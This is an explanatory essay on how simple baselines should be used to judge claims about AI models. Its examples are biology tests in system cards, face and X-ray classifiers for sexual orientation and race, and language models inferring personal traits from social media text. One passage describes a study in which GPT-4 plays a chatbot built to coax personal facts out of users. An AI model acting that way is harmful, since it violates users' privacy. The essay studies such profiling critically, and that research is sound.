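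Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the outcome occurs to the probability that it does not. If *c* is zero, the model's prediction adds no information beyond the baseline's. If *b* stays well above zero, the model's prediction does not fully reflect the simple information.

The researchers fit the equation on one set of cases, then compare its predictions on new cases with those of an equation that has only the baseline. The baseline's predictions must also come from cases it was not fitted to, or it will look stronger than it is. With a very large sample, *c* can be reliably different from zero even when the gain is negligible, so the improvement in Brier score on new cases is more useful. Westfall and Yarkoni's work implies that even a clear improvement may only mean that the baseline's features were measured crudely.

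### What OpenAI's biology tests compare the models with

AI developers report safety tests of new models in documents called *system cards*. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers a model for biology research and describes three tests that use different kinds of baseline.

One test of predicting how changes to a laboratory procedure affect the result compared GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with GPT-5.5, the general model it was built from. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%, a margin of 0.17 when measured as a share of the gap between GPT-5.5's score and 100%. OpenAI used proprietary data, which makes it unlikely that either model had memorised the answers. But the comparison measures only what the extra training added, and a simple method might also score 55%.

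In a second test, OpenAI tried to make simple methods fail. Each problem presents five similar protein designs. Only one binds to its target, but OpenAI doesn't tell the model how many do. All five have high confidence scores from AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures, so the model can't succeed just by looking for a high score. But the scores could still differ, and always choosing the highest might do better than chance. OpenAI could check this by running that rule on the same problems.

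OpenAI proposes 50% correctness as the threshold for concern, reasoning that errors compound over the many steps of a biological project. Picking one design at random would be right 20% of the time, so the threshold corresponds to a margin of 0.38. A model that scored 35% would clearly beat guessing but still fall below the threshold. The threshold makes sense only if "correct" means finding the one design that works. If each design were scored separately, always answering "doesn't work" would be right 80% of the time.

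The data cover 492 binding sites on 43 targets. At 50% accuracy, 492 independent results would give a margin of error of about four points. If results for the same target tended to be right or wrong together, it could be as high as 15 points.

The third test has the most direct baseline. The model competes at designing DNA sequences with Ledidi, a simple method that anyone can download. The test uses 550 starting sequences, and OpenAI set the threshold for significant capability at winning 80% of the paired comparisons. Equal performance would mean winning 50%, so a model that won 60% would be better than Ledidi but still below the threshold. OpenAI reports that the model performed "significantly below this baseline". If "baseline" means Ledidi, the model lost to a simple method, but if it means the 80% threshold, the model could still have won more than half of the comparisons.

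OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers the next version, lists new tasks that involve predicting protein function and virus behaviour. One obvious baseline for such tasks is to copy the result of the most similar known sequence. Another is to use a specialised program that is already public.

Tu (2026) used the second kind of baseline in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, which tested whether language models could predict the next amino acid, or building block, in a protein. Tu chose little-studied proteins because a model could have learned about well-known ones from written descriptions. Tu also tested shuffled versions, which contain the same mix of amino acids in a different order. Anthropic's latest Claude models could predict the real sequences but not the shuffled ones, so they were using more than knowledge of which amino acids are common.

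Claude Fable 5.2 also beat every open specialist model that Tu ran, while Claude Opus 5.5 was "level with" the largest of them. Fable's result is a margin over a strong baseline, but showing that Opus tied with one requires an equivalence test. Each protein provides many predictions, so the bootstrap should resample whole proteins. This is particularly important for the follow-up test, which had only 56 proteins, all published after the models were trained.

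SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside assessment of a later OpenAI model, uses human experts as the baseline. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra with some safeguards off scored about 61% on a test of practical virology knowledge, against 21.6% for experts, a margin of 0.50. It also scored about 61% on an updated test that is more resistant to shortcuts, so its lead is unlikely to come from the shortcuts that the update removed.

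SecureBio left out questions that the model refused to answer, so a strict comparison would score the experts only on the remaining questions. The model's lead over its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was about three points, a margin of 0.07. SecureBio ran the test at least ten times per model, which averages out variation in a model's answers but doesn't show whether the lead would hold on different questions.

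### What 21 results can show

Bio-Probe is a forecasting test in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description. Seven academics supplied 21 results, not yet public, from experiments they ran in 2025 or 2026. The model reads an experiment's background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. OpenAI calls the test exploratory and uses it to study whether a model could help researchers choose which hypotheses to test.

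Using unpublished results is a good way to keep the model from remembering the answers, but it could still guess well. The description that Turner quotes includes no simple baseline. The minimum would be a constant forecast at the base rate. A blind baseline would give the model the hypothesis without the background, to check whether the wording gives the answer away. Biologists from other laboratories could provide a human baseline with little effort, since they would make only 21 forecasts.

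Even with these baselines, 21 results could reveal only a very large margin. Suppose that the experiments supported 7 of the 21 hypotheses. Always answering "no" is then right 14 times, or 67%. With so few cases, researchers should use the exact version of McNemar's test, which compares the number of cases that only the model got right with the number that only the baseline got right. If those numbers are six and zero, the p-value is 2 × (½)⁶ = 0.03. If they are five and zero, it is 0.06. If only the baseline is right on even one case, the model needs eight cases that only it got right, but the baseline made only seven errors. To beat "always no" at the 5% significance level, the model must therefore be right on at least 20 of the 21, including all 14 that the baseline got right.

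AUC is not much more sensitive. With 7 supported hypotheses and 14 unsupported ones, a model that guessed at random would get an AUC between about 0.23 and 0.77 in 95% of such tests.

The Brier score makes better use of the probabilities, but it can't make up for the small sample. A useful forecaster might give a third of hypotheses a 60% chance and the rest a 20% chance. If those probabilities are accurate, the forecaster's skill over a constant forecast of one in three is 0.16, which is within the logistic regression's range in Broward County. With 21 results, the margin of error on that skill is about 0.34. The test would miss the forecaster's skill about 85% of the time, and OpenAI would need around 190 results for an 80% chance of detecting it.

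Those calculations treat the 21 results as independent, but each academic supplied three on average, and results from the same laboratory may resemble one another. Asking the model for more forecasts of the same experiments would not add independent results. A poor score on Bio-Probe would therefore be weak evidence that a model can't forecast experiments, which matters if anyone uses the test to argue that a model is safe.

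## Traits read from faces and medical images

A simple baseline for images can use features that anyone can see or measure, such as glasses, a beard or a patient's weight. Two well-known claims are that models can predict whether someone is gay from a dating photograph and a patient's race from an X-ray. A few visible cues come close to some of the reported scores for sexual orientation, but none of the simple proxies that researchers tried comes near the models' accuracy for race.

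### Sexual orientation from dating photographs

In a 2018 paper, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University compared how well a computer and people could judge sexual orientation from photographs of faces. They used 35,326 photographs of white people who had described themselves as gay or straight on a US dating website. They used VGG-Face, a neural network already trained to recognise the same person in different photographs, to turn each face into 4,096 numbers. They then condensed these to 500 and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the person was gay.

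The AUC was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women with one photograph per person, and 0.91 and 0.83 with five. *A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019) reports that people who judged the same photographs reached only 0.61 for men and 0.54 for women.

An AUC of 0.91 means that a model scores a randomly chosen gay man above a randomly chosen straight man 91% of the time, not that 91% of the men it flags are gay. *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang's reply to their critics, gives the example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 are gay, and of the top ten, nine are. Some critics objected that calling everyone straight would be right 93% of the time, but that figure is an accuracy and can't be compared with an AUC. Kosinski and Wang invite this confusion by describing their AUC as an accuracy of 91%.

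### Seven answers from a questionnaire

In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell suspected that the classifier had learned about grooming and habits rather than facial structure. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you wear eyeshadow?" and "Do you have a beard?", along with questions about gender and sexual orientation.

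The researchers' simplest rule tries to pick out the straight woman from a pair in which the other is a lesbian. If only one of them wears eyeshadow, the rule picks her, and otherwise it picks at random. It is right for 63% of pairs. They then fitted a formula that also used six other survey answers, about make-up, lipstick, long hair, short hair, outdoor work and whether the woman likes how she looks in glasses. The formula was right for 70% of pairs, against 71% for Wang and Kosinski's classifier with one photograph. Height alone was right for only 51%, because although very tall women were more common among the lesbians in the survey, most lesbians are not unusually tall.

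The tie covers only part of the original claim. The essay gives no such score for men, for whom the classifier did better than for women. It reports that straight men under 31 were 75% more likely than men attracted to men to have a beard, goatee or moustache, but doesn't show how well that or any other answer predicts men's orientation. For women, the classifier's AUC rose to 0.83 with five photographs, well above the formula's score.

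The formula and the classifier were also tested on different people. The survey records what a woman says she usually does, while a photograph shows her on one occasion and may not reveal whether she works outdoors. The survey included only 253 women who identified as lesbian, and the formula's score varied by about three points depending on which respondents the researchers held out for testing. The result makes grooming a plausible explanation, but a strict baseline would use the cues visible in the same photographs.

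Make-up can't explain all of the results, because Wang and Kosinski's second classifier used only the outline of the face and the positions of its features. With five photographs per person, its AUC was 0.85 for men and 0.70 for women. They argued that gay men tend to have narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads, and that this fits a theory about hormones before birth. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues offered the simpler explanation that straight men may hold the camera lower when taking selfies, since a photograph taken from slightly below makes the chin look larger and the nose and forehead smaller.

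The numbers that VGG-Face produces carry information about facial expression and head pose. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite experiments by Tom White, who used these numbers to tell happy expressions from neutral ones 92% of the time and to pick out the faces turned to the right in a set of 576 images without error.

### What two replications found

Leuner repeated the work with 20,910 photographs of people from many countries. Dawei Wang's dissertation, *Where Do We Come From?* (2022), used 31,762 photographs from one US dating website. The relevant chapter also appeared in a journal as *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022). Both researchers also tried simpler classifiers. The table gives AUCs. Leuner's are for one photograph per person, while Dawei Wang averaged over all of each person's photographs.

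| Study | What the classifier used | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leuner | VGG-Face numbers | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Leuner | Positions of facial features | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Leuner | 25 coloured squares | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Dawei Wang | VGG-Face numbers | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Dawei Wang | 12 attributes, such as smiling and glasses | 0.55 | 0.61 |

As a blind baseline, Leuner shrank each photograph to 25 squares, five by five, which left some colour and brightness but no recognisable nose or jaw. Predictions from the squares were as good as predictions from the positions of the facial features. VGG-Face scored higher than the squares by 0.14 for men and 0.18 for women.

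Leuner's scores are hard to interpret because all the photographs of straight people came from one website, while about nine in ten of the photographs Leuner downloaded of gay people came from two others, one for gay men and one for gay women. Websites may compress photographs differently, as Leuner points out, so a classifier could succeed by recognising the website. Dawei Wang avoided this problem by using a single site and matching the groups on age and number of photographs. VGG-Face still predicted orientation well above chance, though less accurately for men than in the original study.

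Leuner also tested particular cues, such as facial hair, which 57% of straight men and 44% of gay men had in these photographs. That difference alone gives an AUC of about 0.57. When Leuner made facial hair equally common in both groups and retrained the classifier, its AUC fell only from 0.68 to 0.67. Facial hair therefore can't explain the result by itself, although the classifier could have used other signs of grooming instead.

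The same control for glasses is less informative. Leuner applied it only to men, and 20% of both gay and straight men wore glasses, so balancing the groups could hardly change anything. Glasses were a stronger cue among women, worn by 20% of lesbians and 4% of straight women, but too few straight women wore them to balance the groups.

The angle of the head correlated at most weakly with sexual orientation (0.16), but Leuner tested each of three angles separately and had already excluded faces turned far from the camera. Leuner also ran the classifiers on three pairs of portraits. Each pair showed the same person from a different camera angle and with different glasses, facial hair or make-up. Each classifier gave the same label to both pictures in a pair. Three pairs are too few to show much, and a classifier that gave nearly every face the same label would also pass.

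Dawei Wang covered more and more of each photograph and retrained the classifier each time. It still beat chance when only a thin border covering 3.3% of the picture was left, and when each photograph was reduced to its average colour. This shows that the borders and colours contain some information about sexual orientation, but not that Kosinski and Wang's original classifier used it. In the heat maps they published, the areas that most affected its predictions were mainly on the face.

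Dawei Wang measured the brightness of the face and the background separately and found that gay men's photographs were brighter in both, by about the same amount. In the original study, gay men's faces had looked brighter on average, and Wang and Kosinski had suggested that testosterone might darken straight men's skin. Lighting, location or editing would explain the difference more simply.

The size of the original result is also in dispute. The statistician Andrew Gelman's post *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* describes an anonymous reanalysis of Wang and Kosinski's shared data that found AUCs below 0.57. Gelman had not checked the reanalysis, and Wang and Kosinski had added noise to the shared data to protect the people in it. Dawei Wang's scores are better evidence because they come from new photographs.

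### Reading facial structure and exposing people

This dispute conflates whether the model uses the structure of a face with whether it can expose people at all.

Kosinski and Wang reply to the first point that VGG-Face was trained to recognise people across photographs, so it should rely on features that don't change. They add that the outline of the face alone predicts orientation, and that their classifier also worked on Facebook photographs. But White's experiments show that VGG-Face's output also reflects expression and pose, and in Leuner's data the outline was one of the least useful parts of the face. Facebook users also choose their own pictures. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe a study in which people identified gay men with about 58% accuracy from photographs the men had posted themselves, and 52% from photographs friends had posted.

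*Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* (Gelman, Mattson and Simpson, 2018) objects to the search for a purely biological signal of sexual orientation, because people recognise one another's orientation within a social context. If the signals are social, a classifier trained on data from one website may fail in another country or ten years later.

Kosinski and Wang point out that even if the differences come entirely from grooming and lifestyle, the threat to privacy may be just as great, because people make many of these choices unconsciously. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues agree that the privacy concerns remain.

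The answer to the first question still affects who is at risk. The people in these photographs had stated their orientation on a dating profile. Someone who hides it may also avoid the styles that would reveal it, so a model that relies on style might fail where one that relies on bone structure would not. Photographs from dating profiles can't show whether a model would work on people who hide their orientation.

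Kosinski (2021) later tested political orientation with better controls in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*. He applied a facial recognition algorithm to photographs of 1,085,795 people from Facebook and dating websites. The algorithm identified the conservative in 72% of pairs of one liberal and one conservative, compared with 55% for people and 66% for a 100-item personality questionnaire. Accuracy was 69% when he controlled for age, gender and ethnicity, so these traits explain only a little of the result. Grooming, expression and background could still explain much of the rest. According to *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, no earlier study had mapped which parts of a photograph lead an algorithm to classify someone as left-wing or right-wing.

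Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2023), in *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images*, removed most of these cues by photographing 591 people in a laboratory and controlling self-presentation, facial expression, head angle and image properties. After they also removed the effects of age, gender and ethnicity, the algorithm's predictions correlated 0.22 with participants' scores on a political orientation scale, and human raters' predictions correlated 0.21.

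A correlation of 0.22 explains about 5% of the variation in the scores. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped and participants are split at the median into liberals and conservatives, that correlation corresponds to getting about 60% of liberal-conservative pairs right. This is well below the 69% from ordinary photographs, but the two studies differ in too many ways for the gap to measure the effect of self-presentation. Kosinski told PsyPost that much of the signal in profile pictures probably comes from choices such as expression and self-presentation.

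The laboratory study is therefore evidence that faces reveal a little about politics even without those choices, but the algorithm did about as well as people, the obvious baseline. The remaining signal need not come from bone structure, because a controlled photograph can still show a person's weight or years of sun exposure, both of which depend partly on how they live.

### Race from X-rays

The case of medical images began with a puzzle. Diagnostic models had made different errors for patients of different races, although doctors know of no reliable sign of race in an X-ray. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, trained standard neural networks to predict the race that patients had reported for themselves. (The journal version is *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022).)

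On three large collections of chest X-rays, neural networks identified Black patients with an AUC between 0.95 and 0.99. When the researchers trained a network on one collection and tested it on another, the AUC was still between 0.96 and 0.98, so it is unlikely that the networks relied only on peculiarities of one hospital's equipment. Networks also worked on other types of image, with AUCs of 0.91 for hands, 0.92 for necks and 0.84 for mammograms. For chest CT scans, the AUC fell from 0.96 to between 0.87 and 0.90 on scans from other hospitals, so part of the original result may have been specific to where the first scans were taken.

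Banerjee and colleagues then listed indirect ways a network might infer race and tested each one separately. The table compares these proxies with the images.

| Evidence | AUC for Black patients |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.95–0.99 |
| Body mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Disease labels | 0.57–0.61 |
| Chest X-ray without bone density information | 0.94–0.96 |
| Mammogram | 0.84 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
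| Breast density and age | 0.61 |

Body mass index, which relates weight to height, predicted race barely better than chance. The researchers also tested the networks within groups of patients with a similar index, where body size could add little to the prediction.

Some diseases are more common among Black patients in the United States, so a network that recognises those diseases could use them to predict race. Disease labels alone predicted race poorly, and the researchers also tested the networks on patients whose X-rays showed no disease.

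Average bone density differs between Black and white patients, but removing bone density information from chest X-rays hardly reduced the score. In mammograms, breast density and age together scored 0.61, compared with 0.84 for the network.

The researchers filtered fine detail out of the X-rays in some tests and broad shapes in others. They also lowered the resolution, added noise and cut the images into patches. The networks could still predict race, and no single region or level of detail accounted for this ability.

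The remaining signal was strong, and nobody could explain it. Disease labels did best on one X-ray collection, where they reached 0.61 and the better of two networks reached 0.97, a margin of 0.92. For mammograms, the margin over breast density and age was 0.59. Leuner's margins over 25 coloured squares were below 0.2.

A few simple explanations are still worth testing. Weak proxies can predict better together, as breast density and age did, so a stronger baseline would combine body mass index, disease, age and sex in one formula. The degradation tests also don't rule out a cue spread across the whole image. For instance, if technicians used different exposure settings for different groups of patients, both a blurred X-ray and a small patch would show the difference. A classifier given only 25 grey squares, like Leuner's coloured ones, would be an easy way to check.

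The human baseline has less evidence behind it than the others. Banerjee and colleagues say that clinical experts can't identify race from these images, but they list no experiment that tested radiologists. A trial that gave people feedback after each image would show whether they could learn to identify race.

The result doesn't extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, including videos from other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well to other institutions. The experiments suggested that the networks inferred race from other characteristics that differ between the groups. A claim that "AI can read race from medical images" should therefore specify the type of image.

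Banerjee and colleagues worry that a diagnostic model might use race without anyone noticing. They took a network trained to detect disease in chest X-rays, left its weights unchanged, and trained only a new final layer to predict race. This layer reached an AUC of 0.86, so the network's internal features contained information about race even though it hadn't been trained to predict it. That doesn't show that the network used the information in its diagnoses. A useful baseline would be the same final layer trained on a network that had never been trained on X-rays, because general-purpose image features might be enough to predict race.

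### Testing visible cues one at a time

Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, can attempt such tasks without training on labelled faces or scans. Blind baselines are more important for these models because they can guess from a lot of general knowledge. Piercy and colleagues' video tests and *When Ads Become Profiles* both included simple baselines, but neither covered faces or X-rays. Anyone who runs such a test should first ask the model to answer with no image, then with only a written list of the person's age, sex and other obvious facts.

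The tests on faces and X-rays suggest the following procedure for any claim about images:

1. **List the cues and record them from the same images.** People or software can note glasses, smiles, camera angle, brightness and background. Anyone doing this by eye should not know which group each person belongs to.
2. **Score each cue alone, then all of them together.** A yes-or-no cue has an AUC of 0.5 plus half the difference between its rates in the two groups. Glasses on 20% of one group and 4% of the other give 0.58. The combined formula is the baseline that the model has to beat, on people whose images played no part in fitting it.
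3. **Hide the feature that the claim is about.** For a claim about faces, this means covering the face and keeping the background, or shrinking the picture to a few pixels. Retraining the classifier on the altered images shows whether they contain the information. Running the original classifier on them helps to show whether it relied on what is missing, although unfamiliar images can also confuse it.
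4. **Make one cue equally common in both groups and retrain.** This is worth doing only for a cue that differed between the groups to begin with. If the score barely moves, the researchers should balance several related cues together, since lipstick can stand in for eyeshadow.
5. **Take both groups from the same source, then test on another.** The same website, camera or hospital should supply all the training images. A second source, again the same for both groups, shows whether the model learned something that holds elsewhere.
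6. **Take new images under controlled conditions.** This is the most expensive step, and a claim about facial structure needs it. A claim that a model can expose people from the pictures they post does not, because the cues are part of what those pictures reveal.

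## Personal attributes and identities inferred from text

*Attribute inference* means working out a personal trait, such as age or income, from other data about the person. Large language models can do this from text without the labelled examples that a word-count classifier needs, and some researchers report that the models are nearly as good at it as people. Re-identification, which means attaching a name to an anonymous account, is a different task and needs different baselines.

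### Agreement with two readers

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested nine language models on comments by 520 Reddit users. The models tried to infer eight attributes: sex, age, location, place of birth, education, occupation, relationship status and income. The best model, GPT-4, gave the right answer as its first guess 85.5% of the time and among its top three 95.2% of the time.

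Two of the researchers read the comments and wrote down what they could infer about the users, without asking the users for the right answers. They rated each label from 1 to 5 for certainty and for difficulty. They could see which discussion group each comment came from, which the models could not, and could search the web in hard cases. The test used the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" about.

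The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful reader. GPT-4 loses a point when it correctly identifies a woman whom the reader mistook for a man, and gains one when both mistake a man for a woman because he posts about make-up. The data can't show which kind of error is more common.

As a check, the researchers labelled about a quarter of the data twice. Where both readers were confident, they agreed on 222 of 246 labels, or 90%. This agreement rate is the study's closest equivalent to a human baseline, because it shows roughly how a second person would score against the first person's answers. GPT-4 came within about five percentage points of that rate with less information.

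The score also leaves out everything the readers could not infer. Eight attributes for 520 users make 4,160 possible labels, and the readers were confident about only a quarter of them. GPT-4 matched about 912 labels, or 22% of the 4,160. It may have been right about some of the others, but there are no confident labels to check those against. The users also came from groups that the researchers chose because people tend to reveal personal facts there, so a typical Reddit user probably reveals less.

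### What guessing would score

The Reddit test did not include a baseline that always guesses the most common answer. Calculating that baseline requires knowing how often each answer occurred, and the researchers kept the dataset private to protect the users. For four of the attributes, though, the models chose from a fixed list, so guessing at random would score, on average, one divided by the number of options. Always guessing the most common answer would score at least that much.

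| Attribute | Labels | Options | GPT-4, first guess | One random guess | Three different random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 2 | 97.8% | 50% | 100% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 4 | 91.5% | 25% | 75% |
| Education | 115 | 6 | 67.8% | 17% | 50% |
| Income | 40 | 5 | 62.5% | 20% | 60% |

Three guesses at a question with two possible answers will always include the right one. Across these four attributes, three random guesses would include the right answer for about 81% of the labels, so GPT-4's three-guess score of 95.2% is much less impressive than it looks. Its first-guess score is more informative, but sex, the easiest attribute, accounts for 26% of the labels. Excluding sex lowers the first-guess score from 85.5% to about 81%.

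For sex, GPT-4 would beat even a strong constant guess. If three-quarters of the labelled users were men, always answering "male" would be right 75% of the time, and GPT-4's margin over that guess would still be 0.91. The income result is far weaker. If half of the users were in one bracket, the margin would be 0.25. With only 40 labels, GPT-4's score has a margin of error of about 15 points, so in that case the test could not show that GPT-4 beats the constant guess.

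Accuracy rose with model size, from 51% for the smallest Llama 2 model (7 billion parameters) to 66% for the largest (70 billion). Always guessing the same answer would be equally accurate at every model size, so the increase is some evidence that the larger models inferred more from the comments.

In a side experiment with census records, Staab and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a baseline that always guesses the most common answer. They gave GPT-4 a few facts about each of 1,000 immigrants in New York and asked it to predict another, for example income from neighbourhood, occupation, relationship status, citizenship and sex. GPT-4 clearly beat the baseline. For income, sex and place of birth, it nearly matched a program trained on records of about 100,000 other people.

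GPT-4's grasp of population statistics could also explain its success at inferring personal attributes from Reddit comments. Once a comment reveals that someone is a nurse in Houston, GPT-4 can estimate the person's income from those two facts alone. Researchers could test this by giving the model only the user's occupation and location, then checking whether adding the full comments improves its estimate.

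### Stated facts, context and style

Many of the Reddit labels required little inference. At difficulty level 1, the user states the fact directly. At level 2, a reader can infer it without much reasoning, as when someone mentions that "my wife and I" are expecting a child. These two levels cover 74% of the 1,184 labels that the researchers originally made. A program that searches for phrases like "I am 19 years old" would find some of them, but the study did not test one.

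Other labels depend on context. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that they live in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre. To see how much GPT-4 could infer from such clues alone, the researchers ran the comments through a commercial tool that blanks out names, places, ages, dates and numbers. They then tested GPT-4 on the five attributes the tool was meant to protect.

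GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on facts that users had stated outright, but only from 77.9% to 64.2% at difficulty level 3, where a reader has to reason from context. A keyword search would probably do badly on the blanked-out comments, so GPT-4 can do something that the simplest baseline can't. However, the tool may have failed to blank out some explicit statements, which would also help GPT-4. The reported drop of 7.7 points at the hardest level comes from a single label out of 13.

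Style is harder to isolate than context, because people who differ in age or sex also write about different things. In another test, researchers asked GPT-3.5 to infer writers' gender from essays in OKCupid dating profiles. Removing every profile that contained an obviously gendered word lowered its accuracy only from 90% to 88%. It was right 80% of the time on essays that students wrote on set topics. Setting the topic removes many clues about interests, though students can still choose different examples. The researchers did not report results for a word-count classifier trained on the same essays, which would show how much the vocabulary alone reveals.

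### Tests with the authors' own answers

An annual competition called PAN provides a better test of gender inference because its organisers supply the authors' gender. Its 2018 dataset has 100 tweets from each author, and half of the authors are women, so always guessing the same gender is right 50% of the time. Staab and colleagues report that GPT-4 was right about 1,715 of 1,900 authors, or 90%. The best competition entry that used only English text, a specialised program trained on 3,000 authors, scored 82.2%. GPT-4's margin over this strong baseline is 0.45, meaning that it closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy.

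The two methods were tested on different authors because the competition's final test set was not available, but an eight-point gap is too large to be explained by sampling. GPT-4 may have seen some of the tweets in training, but that would help little without the gender labels. The result is good evidence that a language model can beat an established method at inferring a trait.

The lead does not hold for every trait or every baseline. Researchers compared GPT-4o with RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that they had trained further for the task, on labelled Reddit posts. GPT-4o scored slightly higher on gender (76% against 72%) but much lower on age (41% against 66%). The researchers wanted usable classifiers for another study and did not try to maximize either model's performance.

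The OKCupid test covered five traits that users had stated in their profiles and used the most common answer as a baseline. GPT-3.5 read about 300 words by each author.

| Trait | Most common answer | GPT-3.5 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% | 0.72 |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% | 0.55 |
| Education | 55.6% | 79% | 0.53 |
| Age (over 30 or not) | 53.2% | 66% | 0.27 |
| Sexual orientation | 93.0% | 67% | −3.7 |

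GPT-3.5 made nearly five times as many errors about sexual orientation (last row) as a baseline that labels everyone straight. An average over the five traits would hide this. Its AUC might still have been above 0.5, but anyone who accepted its answers would mislabel many people.

GPT-3.5 predicted age correctly more often than a constant guess did, but it was too confident when it was wrong. Its Brier score was 0.53, slightly worse than the 0.50 from stating the base rates for everyone. This version of the score adds up the squared errors for all the options, so it runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. Recalibrating the model's probabilities brought its score down to 0.31 and hardly changed its accuracy. Many of the site's users may also have been close to 30, the age the researchers used to divide them into groups.

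Recalibration also improved the score for orientation, from 0.42 to 0.18, which beats the reported baseline of 0.29. But if 93% of the authors were straight, forecasting the base rates for everyone should score about 0.13, so even the recalibrated model probably did no better than that constant forecast.

Personality is harder to infer than most of these traits. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) compared GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's guesses from Facebook posts with users' own answers to a personality questionnaire. The average correlation was 0.29, which accounts for about 8% of the variation between people. Guessing the average score for everyone can't produce such a correlation, because the guess never varies, but guessing from age and gender can, since average personality scores differ somewhat by both. The obvious baseline is therefore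 a formula with just those two variables. GPT-3, an earlier model, came fairly close to an existing trained model when sorting people into broad classes, but with finer classes it did little better than always giving the most common one.

### When a language model writes the comments

Other researchers can't run the missing baselines on a private dataset. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces a public substitute, SynthPAI. GPT-4 invented 300 people and played them in 103 discussion threads, writing 7,823 comments. Each person's profile provides the right answers. Of the 18 language models tested, GPT-4 was again the best, with 76% correct. The models ranked in much the same order as on real comments.

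Testing a model on SynthPAI's invented profiles could reward stereotypes. The researchers told GPT-4 that a person's writing style should strongly reflect their age, gender and background. A 60-year-old man in the dataset therefore writes in the style GPT-4 associates with 60-year-old men. One invented shopkeeper complains that suppliers doubted her "cuz im mujer", using the Spanish word for "woman". A model with the same associations could recover the profile even if real people don't write like that.

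The labelling may add to the problem. A person read the comments and recorded which attributes they could infer, and the researchers kept a label only if it matched the profile. This ensures that the labels are correct, but it removes cases where the reader guessed wrong, including any in which the invented person did not fit a stereotype. Before this step, the reader's labels matched the profiles 83% of the time. Readers of real Reddit comments may make similar errors, and nobody would notice them because there are no profiles to check against.

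The scores don't show whether stereotypes helped GPT-4. It did worse on SynthPAI than on the real comments, including on sex (92.8% against 97.8%), whereas help from stereotypes should have raised its scores. But the invented people were instructed not to state their attributes outright, which made the test harder and could have offset that help. Claude 3 Opus, made by a different company, scored nearly as high as GPT-4, so GPT-4 gained little from reading its own writing, though both models may have learned the same stereotypes.

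Yukhymenko and colleagues also asked 40 people to tell SynthPAI comments from real ones, and they were right only 51.9% of the time. This shows that single comments look real, but nobody can judge from one comment whether the connection between traits and style is realistic. A better check would be to train a word-count classifier to infer gender from SynthPAI comments and then test it on PAN's real authors. If it did well on new SynthPAI users but badly on PAN's authors, the synthetic comments would contain cues that real writing lacks.

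Simulated conversations have a similar weakness. Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 play both a chatbot that tries to learn personal facts and the users who talk to it. The chatbot got the user's sex right in 67.9% of conversations, but there were only 20 user profiles. If 13 of the 20 had the same sex, always guessing that sex would score 65%.

### AutoProfiler and the income guess

Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, tested AutoProfiler, a system that divides the work of profiling a user among four AI agents. On SynthPAI, they compared it with a commercial program that detects personal details in text and with two methods that give a language model all of a user's comments in a single prompt. AutoProfiler scored highest on every attribute with each of six language models.

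The comparison did not include a constant guess as a baseline. For income, always answering "medium" is right 50% of the time, because SynthPAI's published statistics show that half of its 300 profiles have a medium income. The single-prompt scores below are for the method from *Beyond Memorization*.

| Method | Income correct |
|---|---|
| Commercial program | 26.2% |
| Always "medium" | 50% |
| Llama 3, single prompt | 46.7% |
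| Llama 3, AutoProfiler | 50.0% |
| GPT-4, single prompt | 66.7% |
| GPT-4, AutoProfiler | 75.6% |
| GPT-5, single prompt | 68.4% |
| GPT-5, AutoProfiler | 78.9% |

The test covered only users whose income a reader could infer, and incomes in that group may be distributed differently. If the distribution is similar, the commercial program did much worse than a constant guess that ignores the comments, so beating the program means little. Llama 3 only tied with the constant guess, even with AutoProfiler. With GPT-5, AutoProfiler beat the constant guess by 0.58 and the single prompt by 0.33, so it appears to extract some information about income from the comments.

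Part of the lead over the single prompt may come from an unequal comparison. Du and colleagues apparently reused the single-prompt GPT-4 scores that Yukhymenko and colleagues had published, since the scores on all eight attributes are identical. Those scores came from an older version of GPT-4, but the version probably made little difference, because the other single-prompt method scored almost the same. The amount of computing may matter more. In a test on Twitter users, the four agents processed 2.3 times as much input text as one agent working alone. A stronger baseline would run the single prompt several times and combine the answers.

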